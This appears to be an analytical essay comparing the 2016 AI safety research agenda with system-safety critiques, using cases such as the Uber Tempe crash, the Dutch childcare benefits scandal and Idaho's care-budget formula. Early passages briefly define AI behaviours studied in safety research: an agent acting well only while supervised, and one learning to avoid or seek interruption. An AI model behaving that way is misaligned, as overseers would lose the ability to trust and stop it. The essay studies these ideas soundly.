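Amodei and colleagues defined exploration as a machine taking actions that don't seem ideal given what it knows, in order to learn more. Uber's car instead followed the path that its software calculated to be best, and the calculation was wrong. The company was exploring in the sense that it ran risks to gather data, but its managers made that choice. The case fits only because Raji and Dobbe used a looser definition, which includes any harm that occurs while a company collects training examples.

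Raji and Dobbe borrowed two other terms in a similar way. They compared the distracted Uber operator to "absent supervision". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, uses that term for the problem of an agent that behaves well while a supervisor is present and badly when the supervisor leaves. They described the Tesla driver's ability to override Autopilot as "safe interruptibility", a term Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong introduced in 2016 for preventing a learning agent from learning to avoid or seek interruption. Neither car had any such tendency. AI safety researchers had studied machines that might resist being stopped, whereas the danger in Tempe and Williston was that nobody tried to stop the car in time. This difference supports Raji and Dobbe's argument better than their use of the terms does.

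Parts of the 2016 agenda do apply to the Tempe crash. In their discussion of exploration, Amodei and colleagues suggested giving a robot helicopter a hard-coded manoeuvre that overrides its learned behaviour near the ground. Volvo's emergency braking served much the same purpose, and Uber turned it off. Amodei and colleagues also considered having a machine check risky actions with a human. They warned that events may move too fast for this, and that designers must find a safe action for the machine to take while it waits. Uber's software waited one second for its operator without braking.

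Distributional shift, which Raji and Dobbe left out, is a closer match than exploration. Amodei and colleagues wanted a machine in unfamiliar conditions to detect that it was performing badly and then act cautiously or ask for help. Reclassifying the same object several times in four seconds is strong evidence that something is wrong, and a cautious design would have slowed the car. An engineer who had taken the 2016 agenda seriously might therefore have built a car that didn't kill Herzberg. But the agenda didn't cover how many people to put in the car or who should watch the recordings.

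### Side effects that no agent caused

Raji and Dobbe used the Netflix Prize as an example of negative side effects. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could make its film recommendations ten per cent more accurate. It published about 100 million ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, without their names, for contestants to use. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, soon showed that they could identify some of these subscribers by comparing the ratings with film reviews on a public website. Subscribers sued in 2009. One, suing as Jane Doe, was a mother who had kept her homosexuality private and feared that her viewing history would reveal it. Netflix settled the case in 2010 and cancelled a second contest.

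Raji and Dobbe offered the Netflix case as evidence that companies sometimes do harm knowingly. They pointed out that Netflix got a better product while its subscribers lost some of their privacy. The subscribers had grounds to sue because American law protects video rental records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubted that Netflix would have backed down without that law. They noted that worries about screen addiction among young people, where the law offers less help, had not changed companies' decisions much.

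The case only partly supports this accusation. When Netflix released the first set of ratings, it believed that removing the names had made them anonymous, so the harm from that release looks more like an ordinary mistake. The accusation fits the second contest better, because Netflix announced that contest after the two researchers had published their results, and planned to include subscribers' ages, genders and postcodes.

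A more serious problem is that this harm, unlike the cleaning robot's broken vase, did not come from an AI agent's actions. Netflix's staff published the ratings before anyone had built the winning system. Amodei and colleagues had also explicitly set privacy aside as a separate topic. The Netflix case shows that companies can do harm while building AI, but it doesn't reveal a fault in the 2016 account of side effects.

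Raji and Dobbe were aware of the difference and thought it was important. They argued that building a model can do harm before the model does anything at all, and gave three examples:

- **Privacy.** Developers need millions of photographs of faces to train and test face recognition.
- **Labour.** They often pay people very little to label data, some of it disturbing.
- **Energy.** Computing and storing data on this scale worsens climate change, which does most harm to people on low incomes.

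All of these harms could be losses in Leveson's sense, provided that the people who suffer them count as stakeholders. But if safety includes every way in which an industry can hurt someone, the word no longer helps an engineer decide what to examine first. System safety avoids this problem by requiring analysts to identify a hazard as well as a loss. In data labelling, the hazard might be a worker having to view violent images for hours without a break, and a constraint could limit the time. Raji and Dobbe listed the harms and called for attention to the imbalance of power behind them, but didn't identify hazards or constraints.

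### Watson and the four patients

Raji and Dobbe's example of scalable oversight was the Oncology Expert Advisor, which used IBM's Watson software to recommend cancer treatments. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a machine when the true test of its work takes too much time or money to apply often. By their account, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on the advisor over five years and then abandoned it.

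Raji and Dobbe wrote that privacy law kept Watson from using cancer patients' records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. They saw these as a proxy for clinical experience, and thought the proxy made Watson's advice too general and slow to change. In 2018 American regulators approved a new drug for tumours with a particular genetic mutation, wherever in the body they occurred. The evidence came from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines and began to test lung cancer patients for the mutation. A doctor who knows how the mutation drives a tumour can learn a lot from four recoveries, but Watson would not have changed its recommendations because of them, since it went by the number of published cases.

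The example is a good illustration, but it can't explain what happened at MD Anderson. Raji and Dobbe wrote that the programme shut down "as a result" of such problems, yet the article they cite for the shutdown appeared in 2017, a year before the drug's approval. The story about the four patients came from a doctor at a different hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, which had helped IBM train a separate product. The document they cite for Watson's shortcomings is a review of the project's procurement, and its auditors said they were giving no opinion on the system's scientific basis or what it could do.

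Their account also says that Watson put patients at risk of worse care, and that no doctor trusted it enough to use it on a patient. If the second statement is right, the hospital lost money, but the doctors' refusal to rely on the tool protected patients from bad advice. In system safety terms, this part of the control structure worked. That makes the case an odd choice for a paper about safety failures, but a useful one for studying what prevents them.

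The new drug fits distributional shift at least as well as scalable oversight, since medicine changed after Watson had learned from the literature. Raji and Dobbe also drew the practical lesson that only some tasks suit machine learning, which none of the five problems covers. They thought IBM's genomics product had been its most successful use of Watson in medicine because genetic data are plentiful and doctors record them consistently. A hospital can therefore make itself safer by choosing a more suitable task, without improving the model.

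### Three lessons from four cases

The first of Raji and Dobbe's three closing recommendations was to study errors in engineering practice as well as flaws in theory. These include errors in specifying a task and in testing, integrating and maintaining the finished system. The Tempe crash strongly supports this recommendation. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking because it had trouble making two systems work together, and after the crash it solved the problem by changing the frequency of its own radars. Amodei and colleagues did include errors in implementing machine learning in their definition of an accident, but none of their five problems is about the ordinary work of putting a system together.

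The second recommendation was to identify safety problems inductively, by studying real cases. Aviation has done this for a century. Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, argued that people who govern AI should learn from air crash investigators, who "kick tin" as they pick through wreckage. These investigators try to understand a whole system and don't assign blame. But their findings help only if people act on them. Macrae noted that Tesla had not even acknowledged the recommendations it received after the Florida crash, and that Uber gave itself five years to build a full safety management system. The NTSB judged Uber more favorably. The company had already created an independent safety department, put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away.

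By this standard, Raji and Dobbe's own study was thin. They chose each of their four main cases because it seemed to match a definition. Cases chosen this way can show that a definition misses something, but not how often. Their statement that reported causes are "hardly ever" technical needs a count, which they didn't make. In a better test, people who didn't know the hypothesis would classify the causes of every investigated failure in some field over several years. The test would also include all five problems. Raji and Dobbe left out reward hacking and distributional shift without giving a reason, and distributional shift would have accounted for part of two of their cases.

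Induction is also limited to accidents that have already happened, which matters to people who worry about more powerful AI. Amodei and colleagues wanted to find problems that would become more important as machines grew more autonomous, and a fictional robot may be more useful for that than a real car. The two methods work best together. Reasoning in advance may be the only protection against a first accident so severe that nobody could learn from it afterward, while studying real cases shows whether that reasoning has missed something as basic as a bored employee looking at a phone.

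The third recommendation was to let a wide range of affected people discuss what a system must do to be safe, with a real chance to dissent, so that a few developers and entrepreneurs don't decide alone. Raji and Dobbe's cases support this recommendation least. People in Tempe had little say in whether Uber tested cars on their streets, which may be unjust, but nothing in the investigation shows that asking them would have saved Herzberg. The NTSB instead recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test, with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have a group of experts evaluate each application. This would strengthen the control structure without giving the public a vote. The case for deliberation has to rest on arguments about values, which Dobbe made with Gilbert and Mintz.

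Defenders of the 2016 agenda can reply that it never claimed to cover every kind of harm. That reply works against the Netflix case and the harms of building models. It works less well against Tempe, which was an accident even by the agenda's own broad definition, since Uber's designers wanted a car that drove safely and built one that killed someone. Someone who classified the crash by where the design process went wrong would find real faults in the software and could stop there, without learning why one operator was alone with her phone. Raji and Dobbe showed how easy this mistake would be to make, but not that any company or investigator had made it by following the 2016 list.

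### Wider lists

Other researchers, including some closer to AI safety, were already trying to take a broader view of AI's risks. A year before the ICLR workshop, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. People usually divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the system that behaved unexpectedly or the person who abused it. They added a third category, *structural risk*, to cover how a technology changes people's circumstances and how those circumstances affect the way people build and use it.

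Structural risk can exist even when every machine works and nobody misuses one. If AI made submarines that carry nuclear missiles much easier to find, a government that depends on them to deter an attack might fear losing them and be quicker to fire in a crisis. Engineers could not remove this danger by correcting an objective function.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discussed the Tempe crash. They cited reports that Uber's engineers had turned off emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. This would trace the decision to competitive pressure, a cause one step further back than the company's safety culture. The NTSB's findings, published later that year, neither confirm nor refute this explanation, because they cover radar interference and false alarms but not competition. Structural explanations are often hard to confirm or refute.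 Competition may well have influenced Uber, but its influence is harder to establish than phone use, which can be checked in records. Other companies under similar pressure also kept two people in each car, including General Motors' Cruise, according to Fortune.

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda, later helped to replace it with a broader one. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which they wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini, groups the field's problems under four headings. *Robustness* is about withstanding unusual events and attacks, *monitoring* is about detecting hazards such as unfamiliar inputs or hidden behaviour, and *alignment* is about giving models objectives that are safe to pursue. The fourth, first called "external safety" and later *systemic safety*, covers hazards in a model's surroundings. Hendrycks and colleagues recognised that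 a machine learning system is more likely to fail, or to fall into the wrong hands, if the institutions that run it are insecure or make poor decisions.

That is a substantial concession to the view that safety depends on more than the model, but most of the projects they proposed under this heading were new uses for machine learning. For example, models could help to defend computer networks or forecast events for political leaders. This made sense for an agenda addressed to machine learning researchers, who can build such tools, but it would have only partly addressed Uber's problem. A researcher could develop a camera that notices when a driver stops watching the road, and Uber did install one after Herzberg's death. But the old cameras had already been recording the operators, and no manager at Uber had the job of checking the recordings.

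## Why can a reliable model be part of an unsafe system?

The cameras in Uber's test cars and the braking software in Joshua Brown's Tesla worked as their engineers had intended. In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe used accidents of this kind to argue that good software doesn't make a system safe. He wrote that engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries have known this for decades, and that most people who build or regulate AI have yet to learn it from them.

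Dobbe organised the chapter around seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, each meant to replace an old assumption, such as the belief that highly reliable software is safe. He kept her wording almost unchanged and added his reading of what each lesson means for AI.

| | Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's reading for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, including the people who act on a model's output |
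| 2 | Accidents involve the entire sociotechnical system, and a chain of events can't describe them adequately | Work out which limits on people and software would prevent the harm, and who must enforce them |
| 3 | Probabilities may not be the best way to understand and communicate risk | Training only makes bad outputs less likely, so write down the dangerous situations and add fail-safes |
| 4 | Operators' errors are a product of their working environment | Make sure designers, operators and affected people share an accurate picture of how the system behaves |
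| 5 | Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe | Check what developers have asked the software to do, and include vendors and cloud platforms in the analysis |
| 6 | Systems tend to drift towards higher risk, in ways that people can predict and prevent | Keep watching after release, through audits, investigations and reporting systems |
| 7 | Blame is the enemy of safety | Build organisations in which people can report mistakes and learn from them |

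Most of the argument depends on what Leveson holds about reliability, constraints and drift.

### Reliability and safety

Engineers define *reliability* as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given period and under given conditions. A chemical plant is reliable but unsafe if it makes its product every day while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. *Engineering a Safer World* also describes parts that fail without doing harm. On old railways, if the cable controlling a signal broke, a weight pulled the signal's arm to "stop" and the trains halted.

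Sometimes a designer has to give up some safety to get more reliability. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside is higher and the explosion does more damage.

Leveson also distinguishes a system's purpose from the constraints on how it may achieve that purpose. The plant's purpose is to make chemicals, and not harming the neighbours is a constraint on how it makes them. Developers of machine learning models tend to concentrate on the purpose. They train a model to score well on an objective, and Dobbe points out that this objective combines many different dangerous situations into a single number without requiring anyone to specify them. A model can therefore do well on average and still fail in a dangerous situation.

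His main example is a program that predicts crime for the police. Researchers can adjust its predictions until they satisfy some measure of fairness, but officers still decide how to act on them. If officers keep making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, those arrests become training data for the next version, and the bias comes back.

Leveson's view of reliability leads her to consider Failure Modes and Effects Analysis unsuitable for safety work. Some of Dobbe's colleagues might not welcome this conclusion, since the method is the main tool in the 2020 audit by Raji and her co-authors at Google.

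### Chains of events and missing constraints

People usually explain an accident as a chain of events. Leveson objects that somebody has to choose where the chain begins, and often chooses a person who is convenient to blame. In June 1972, a cargo door came open on a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the pilot had taught himself to steer with the engines alone and landed safely. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, attributed the incident entirely to the baggage handler who had closed the door, and decided that it only had to stop handlers from forcing the door shut. In March 1974, the cargo door opened on a full DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

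Chain-of-events thinking may not have been to blame, though. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, federal investigators and a subcontractor's engineers had recommended changes to the aircraft's design after Windsor. They had followed the chain back far enough, but the regulator didn't order the changes until after the Paris crash. The case is better evidence for paying attention to enforcement than for abandoning chain-of-events analysis.

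In 1975 the regulator imposed a constraint that all wide-bodied jets be able to tolerate a hole of twenty square feet in the fuselage. This protects an aircraft whether the hole is caused by a careless baggage handler, a bad latch, a modest-sized bomb or something nobody has thought of yet. Investigators who look only for the first event in a chain tend to fix only that event. Dobbe would put a similar constraint on Tesla's Autopilot, requiring that the software either recognise a lorry crossing its path or not run on roads where its mistakes can be dangerous.

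### Drift

A Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, stored methyl isocyanate, a chemical that produces great heat on contact with water. In December 1984 a worker washed out some pipes, water leaked into a tank, and the escaping gas killed 2,000 people by conservative estimates. The company and the Indian government blamed the worker.

But demand for the chemical had fallen sharply after 1981, and managers had been cutting costs. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, they halved the maintenance and operating staff and abolished the job of the supervisor who should have overseen the washing. They also switched off the refrigeration that was supposed to keep the chemical below 5°C, and raised the alarm's threshold to match the new temperature of nearly 20°C. Two years before the disaster, auditors from the parent company had warned about leaking valves and about workers who cleaned filters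 without inserting the proper safety disks, but nobody made sure that the plant fixed these problems.

Leveson takes her explanation from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Many people, each under pressure to save time or money, make decisions that look sensible to them but together use up the margin of safety. After that, almost any slip can cause an accident. In *Safety-III*, Leveson adds that a long run without losses makes people overconfident, because they take it as proof that the risk has gone down.

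It's hard to tell how strong this tendency is. Bhopal is in the book because it exploded, and there must be many plants whose managers cut costs without causing an accident. Systems can also drift toward safety, as aviation has over the decades, which Leveson often points out. Her lesson makes more sense as a claim that cost and competition weaken protections unless somebody has the job of resisting that pressure.

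Dobbe uses the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate the importance of safety culture, but it would illustrate drift just as well. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019. By Dobbe's account, competition drove Boeing to put new engines on an old design, and the company bypassed checks on how the engines would affect the aircraft's automatic behaviour. Both planes went into dives from which their confused pilots couldn't recover. Although aviation is famous for its safety culture, Dobbe blames the culture inside Boeing for the crashes.

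The software, which Dobbe describes only as a calibration algorithm, was a flight control program called MCAS. It pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Although the sensor gave bad data, the software did what Boeing had designed it to do. A better sensor, or a program that compared two sensors, might have saved both aircraft.

To catch drift early, Dobbe recommends audits, investigations of small incidents, and systems for reporting trouble. He considers the lesson about blame the most important of the seven because people won't use a reporting system if they expect punishment. This lesson is slightly at odds with the research community's emphasis on accountability. Dobbe's answer comes from Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, who wants organisations to decide in advance how they will judge a risky act, who will take part, and who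 will choose those people.

### What a controller needs

To apply these ideas to government offices as well as machines, Dobbe used what he calls a *process model*. (Leveson uses the term more narrowly, for a controller's picture of what it controls.) A controller is any person, organisation or program that steers a process. It needs four things to do so safely, and the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, is an example of how they work.

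- **A goal**, which includes the safety constraints. The captain had to get to Dover on schedule, and he must not sail with the bow doors open.
- **A means of action.** He could keep the ship at the dock.
- **Observability**, or a way to find out what state the process is in. He couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse, and there was no light to indicate whether they were shut.
- **A model** of the process, from which to work out what his actions would do. In his, the doors were shut.

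In 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sailed with its bow doors open while the crewman who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin, and 193 people died. Dobbe adds that when an AI system makes some of the decisions, the human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

Leveson thinks accidents often happen because the controller's model doesn't match reality. The controller may then do something unsafe, fail to do something that safety requires, do the right thing too early or too late, or keep doing it for too long or stop too soon. The captain, for example, was right to sail for Dover but did so too early.

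### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dobbe applied the process model to his own country, the Netherlands. He began with SyRI (System Risk Indication), which the Dutch government had developed to detect benefits and tax fraud by building statistical risk profiles. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down SyRI and the law behind it for violating the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges objected that the law didn't specify which facts could justify concluding that somebody posed an increased risk.

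Dobbe next discussed the childcare benefits scandal, which is easily confused with the previous case. It involved a different program, run by the benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, which was then part of the tax authority. According to Dobbe, officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars, and he also mentions divorces and suicides. He thought it clear that AI systems had "played a central role", with algorithms that discriminated by ethnicity and income. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) went further and blamed "a xenophobic algorithm based on racial profiling".

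The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had examined the program in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). The program learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with them on several dozen points, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores. One of the points was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the authority found unlawful and discriminatory. The agency stopped using citizenship in October 2018, but only because it no longer improved the predictions.

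So the discrimination was real, although Dobbe's term "ethnicity" is not quite right, because the program didn't use a second nationality or distinguish between foreign nationalities. He was more accurate about income. A 2022 government analysis found that a second indicator also had a discriminatory effect, and that the people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch citizenship.

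The "central role" is more doubtful. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (December 2024), the agency's own study of the consequences, reports that officials made every decision about whether a family was entitled to money. The program only chose which files they looked at, about 67,000 applications for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. (The second number counts applications and resembles Dobbe's 26,000 families only by coincidence.) These files belonged to more than 80,000 people, of whom the government has recognised about 5,500 as victims of the scandal. If Dobbe's total is right, the program never selected the files of nearly four out of five victims.

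Many families came under suspicion in another way, through a special team that looked for organised fraud, usually by investigating childcare providers and the parents who used them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that officials doing this work looked up nationalities with ordinary database queries, without machine learning. In two investigations they retrieved every applicant of a particular nationality. The authority called this discriminatory too.

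Dienst Toeslagen also compared 1,200 files that the program had selected with 1,200 that officials had checked for other reasons. It found no sign that officials had treated the program's selections more harshly. Excluding people the researchers had picked because they were known victims, 146 of the 500 childcare applicants in the program's group were later recognized as victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group.

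This finding is weaker evidence in the program's favour than it appears. The agency investigated itself, with two outside professors checking the method. It built both samples to contain the same mix of outcomes, so the comparison can't show whether families selected by the program lost their benefits more often. Even if both groups were treated equally harshly, the study accepts that a strict application of the law, combined with institutional bias, devastated some families. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 was more critical of the program itself, saying it lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias. BTW Media summarises the inquiries as finding failures across the executive, the legislature and the judiciary.

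This evidence suggests that the program helped decide which families officials would examine, while the law and the officials caused most of the harm. That weakens Dobbe's claims about AI but strongly supports his claims about systems.

### The agency as controller

Dobbe applied the four conditions mainly to the AI system. The system used illegitimate data to inform decisions, had no representation of what those decisions did to families, and lacked safeguards. But a program that only sorts files controls little, so the conditions are more revealing if the agency is treated as the controller.

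The goals of the Dutch benefits system changed. It was built on trust and paid people in advance, before checking their claims, but from 2011 politicians wanted more done about fraud. The pressure grew after a gang registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. This was a kind of drift, though politicians chose it openly, unlike the quiet cost-cutting at Bhopal. The agency could delay, reduce, stop or reclaim a benefit, but it had poor information about the cases it handled. Officials couldn't see why the program had picked a file, and they could learn little about a parent from an unanswered letter.

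The agency's model of the families was worse. According to the 2024 inquiry, the program was originally meant to find applications that were likely to contain errors, but in practice people confused errors with fraud. The program may have worked tolerably well by its original standard, since officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the cases it selected. Some of those decisions were probably wrong, so this rate is an imperfect measure of accuracy. A parent who had filled in a form incorrectly could be a true positive for the program without having committed fraud.

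The figures that Dienst Toeslagen published include examples of all four kinds of control error. Officials took an unsafe action when they labelled families as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could take away their right to repay in instalments. They applied this label after nearly 12 per cent of the childcare selections, and during some periods a debt above a certain size was enough to trigger it. They omitted a required safety action when they didn't send reminders. In the program's childcare sample, 221 parents didn't fully answer a request for documents, and only 71 of them got a second letter, although the law required one before the agency could stop a benefit.

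Some departments also acted too early, stopping payments in the same letter that reminded the parent to reply. Checks also continued for too long. An official could mark a parent for special treatment, which sent every later change to a manual check, and the instructions were unclear about when to do this. The agency has since deleted all such marks that were more than a year old.

A more accurate program would not have prevented any of these errors, because the program did not make them. Dobbe's suggested remedy addresses them better. He argued that if the agency had included the effect of a wrong accusation on a family's finances and health in its model, it would have seen the need for constraints such as proper legal protection for people who disagreed with a verdict.

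### A better model and more wrongful penalties

An invented example makes it possible to separate the effect of a model from the effect of the office that uses it. Suppose a benefits agency screens $N$ honest families for fraud, its model wrongly flags a share $e$ of them, and appeals correct a share $a$ of those mistakes. The number of families it wrongly penalises is

$$W = N \times e \times (1 - a)$$

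All the numbers below are made up.

| Invented case | Honest families screened | Wrongly flagged | Corrected on appeal | Wrongly penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20,000 | 5% | 80% | 200 |
| New model, no other change | 20,000 | 2% | 80% | 80 |
| New model, more screening | 100,000 | 2% | 80% | 400 |
| New model, more screening, no appeals | 100,000 | 2% | 0% | 2,000 |

Suppose an agency's model improves, so that it wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest families instead of 5, but the agency also screens more families and stops hearing appeals. If it now screens 100,000 honest families, it wrongly penalises 2,000 of them, up from 200 before the changes. An agency could easily make these changes together, because an accurate model gives it a reason to screen more people and an excuse to stop hearing appeals. To get back down to 200 wrongful penalties through accuracy alone, it would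 need a model that wrongly flagged only one honest family in 500.

The second row is just as important. It shows that the better model spares 120 families if nothing else changes. Because the formula is a product, a model that never flagged an honest family would also reduce wrongful penalties to zero, however badly the office behaved. The error rate therefore still matters, although the example shows that lowering it doesn't guarantee a safer system.

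### Systems that don't work

Five months after Dobbe finished his chapter, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made a contrasting argument in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, published at FAccT. Selbst, who had helped to describe the five traps, was a co-author. They argued that critics of AI focused so much on its ethics that they neglected to ask whether it worked, which it often didn't. A Michigan program called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

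From a public database of more than 800 controversies involving AI and algorithms, the researchers selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a product described as using AI or data caused harm because the technology failed. They sorted the failures into four groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No data could support the prediction | Researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to detect criminality from faces |
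| Engineering failures | Bad design, careless building or missing safety features | Idaho set disabled people's care budgets with a formula built on corrupt data |
| Failures after release | New conditions, attacks or unexpected uses | Google's search, asked what to do during a seizure, returned advice on what not to do |
| Communication failures | False or misleading claims | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |

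Idaho's developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors before they could build the formula. In Britain, the company behind an English test used voice recognition to look for students who had sent someone else to take the test. The company classified 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the government began cancelling visas without an expert opinion on the evidence. Experts later disagreed about whether the method's error rate was closer to 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

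Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that it is simpler to object to a product because it doesn't work than because it is unethical. People can debate whether a working product's benefits outweigh its harms, but a broken one shouldn't be on the market. They applied this to AI safety too, and thought that fears about misaligned objectives presupposed an industry able to make AI carry out any objective at all. That criticism no longer fits the most capable models well, but it still applies to many of the products that governments buy.

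These cases are hard to reconcile with Leveson's fifth lesson, that making software more reliable will have little effect on safety. In Idaho, software built on decent data would have made a great difference. Leveson could reply that, in engineering, something counts as a failure only if it breaks a requirement. If Idaho never specified how accurate the formula had to be, the formula met its requirements and the requirements were at fault. But this defence makes the lesson nearly impossible to refute. It also fits machine learning poorly, since developers often train a model on examples because they can't write down what it should do.

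The disagreement is smaller in practice than in theory. Raji and colleagues count the lack of a working appeals process as a missing safety feature, and Leveson would call it an unenforced constraint. Idaho had people to review appeals, but they felt they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question the formula's results. Fixing either the formula or the appeals process would have helped.

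The paper cannot show how much harm comes from broken components overall, because it covers only cases in which the technology itself failed and deliberately excludes failures in its surroundings. It does establish that broken components are common enough to deserve attention in their own right. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reproduced the paper's categories in a discussion of general-purpose AI.

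### A finding or a definition?

*Engineering a Safer World* calls statements about the "safety of the valve" meaningless unless they include the valve's surroundings. This follows from defining safety as the absence of losses, not from testing valves, since a valve on a shelf causes no losses. Leveson and Dobbe nevertheless both treat the statement that safety is an emergent property as something engineers learned from experience.

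The statement is useful as a definition because it means that nobody can certify a model as safe without specifying who will use it and for what. But no accident could count against it, even one in which a single part broke and everything else worked perfectly. It also doesn't show engineers where to put their effort. Whether a poison kills depends on the dose and the person who swallows it, but it still makes sense to put a warning on the bottle. AI safety researchers could accept the definition and keep working on the model because they consider it the most dangerous part.

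To show that researchers have been looking in the wrong place, the critics need to establish that most harm from AI comes from the way working parts interact, or that improving the parts does little good. Leveson offers some evidence for a claim of this kind, citing Robyn Lutz's study of 387 errors that engineers found while testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially dangerous errors came mostly from gaps in the written requirements and misunderstandings about how the software fitted in with the rest of the craft, rather than from coding mistakes. But careful engineers had specified that software in detail, so the study is a poor guide to what goes wrong when a state government buys a formula built on corrupt records. Nobody has yet done a similar count for AI.

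Dobbe doesn't always keep to the definition of safety as a property of the whole system rather than of any single component. He writes that large language models are "unsafe by design" because they are complex and it is difficult to impose safety requirements on them. Under that definition, a model on its own can't be unsafe.

### Who is under control?

At the end of the chapter, Dobbe warned that the system safety methods he drew on will always "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", because anyone who uses them has to draw a boundary, decide what counts as a hazard and assign people roles. He didn't think this was necessarily bad, but he wanted designers to be open about it and to give vulnerable people a say. He also thought that nobody could apply the methods to AI straightforwardly, and that one of their best uses might be to show when not to use AI at all.

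The process model is a good example of what he was worried about. In his diagram of government decision-making, government agencies are the controllers and households are the process they control. A controller needs to observe its process, so an agency needs to know what a wrong accusation does to a family's finances and health. The obvious way for a government to find out is to link more databases about the family. SyRI was built to profile people from government data, and a court struck it down. Appeals are a safer source of the same information because the family decides what to reveal and can also tell the agency that it is wrong.

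## Can a formula settle what counts as safe?

Dobbe and colleagues argued in their 2021 article that even if engineers knew exactly how each possible design of a system would affect people, they might still not know which design to call safe. This argument goes beyond what they took from Leveson, whose definition of safety lets stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable. Dobbe and colleagues asked what happens when stakeholders have no shared standard of what is acceptable, and they took much of their answer from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

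### Two desserts and two designs

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, imagines a diner who can have apple pie or lemon sorbet and cares only about which tastes better. The diner tries both and finds that neither does. They might be equally tasty, but there is a way to check. Add whipped cream to the pie, so that it tastes better than before. If the diner still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet, the plain pie and the sorbet can't have been equal. This is Chang's small-improvement argument, and it has five steps:

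1. Someone compares two options, A and B, and finds that neither beats the other.
2. A small improvement turns A into A+, which beats A.
3. A+ still doesn't beat B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything that beats A would also beat B, so A+ would beat B. Step 3 rules this out.
5. So B is neither better than A, nor worse, nor equal to it.

Chang uses desserts because people are the authority on how food tastes to them, so missing information can't explain the diner's trouble choosing. She thinks the same trouble can arise when more is at stake, such as when a patient has to choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

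The argument also applies to software. Suppose developers are building a tool for screening reports of child abuse, like the imaginary one in the audit by Raji and her colleagues at Google, and they know what each design would do in a year. The figures in this example are invented.

| Design | Children in danger whom it finds | Innocent families it sends for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 900 |
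| B | 80 | 400 |
| A+ | 90 | 890 |

An official who has studied these figures may judge that neither A nor B is better. A+ is clearly better than A, because it finds the same number of children and spares ten more families. But sparing those ten families probably won't lead the official to judge A+ better than B. If A+ is not better than B, then A and B were not equally good.

No single score can represent that judgement. Let $c$ be the number of children found, $f$ the number of innocent families investigated, and $w$ the weight of one such investigation compared with finding one child. The score is

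$$S = c - wf$$

A and B tie only if $w = 0.02$, which makes finding one more child worth exactly 50 investigations of innocent families. Both designs then score 72, but A+ scores 72.2, so it beats B. At any other weight, either A or B was already ahead. Any formula that gives each design a single number has the same problem, however complicated it is, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

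The whole argument depends on step 3. It shows what follows if the official's judgement is sound, but it doesn't refute the objection that the official ought to prefer A+ and hasn't thought hard enough.

### Options on a par

Chang rejects several other explanations of why such choices are hard. One is that the options are *incommensurable*, which in her usage means that no common unit measures them. But people easily rank things without a unit, as when they judge that a lifetime's achievement does more for someone's well-being than a slice of pie. Another is that the options are *incomparable*, meaning that no comparison between them holds. Chang objects that nobody could then choose between them rationally, whereas people seem to choose careers and places to live for good reasons.

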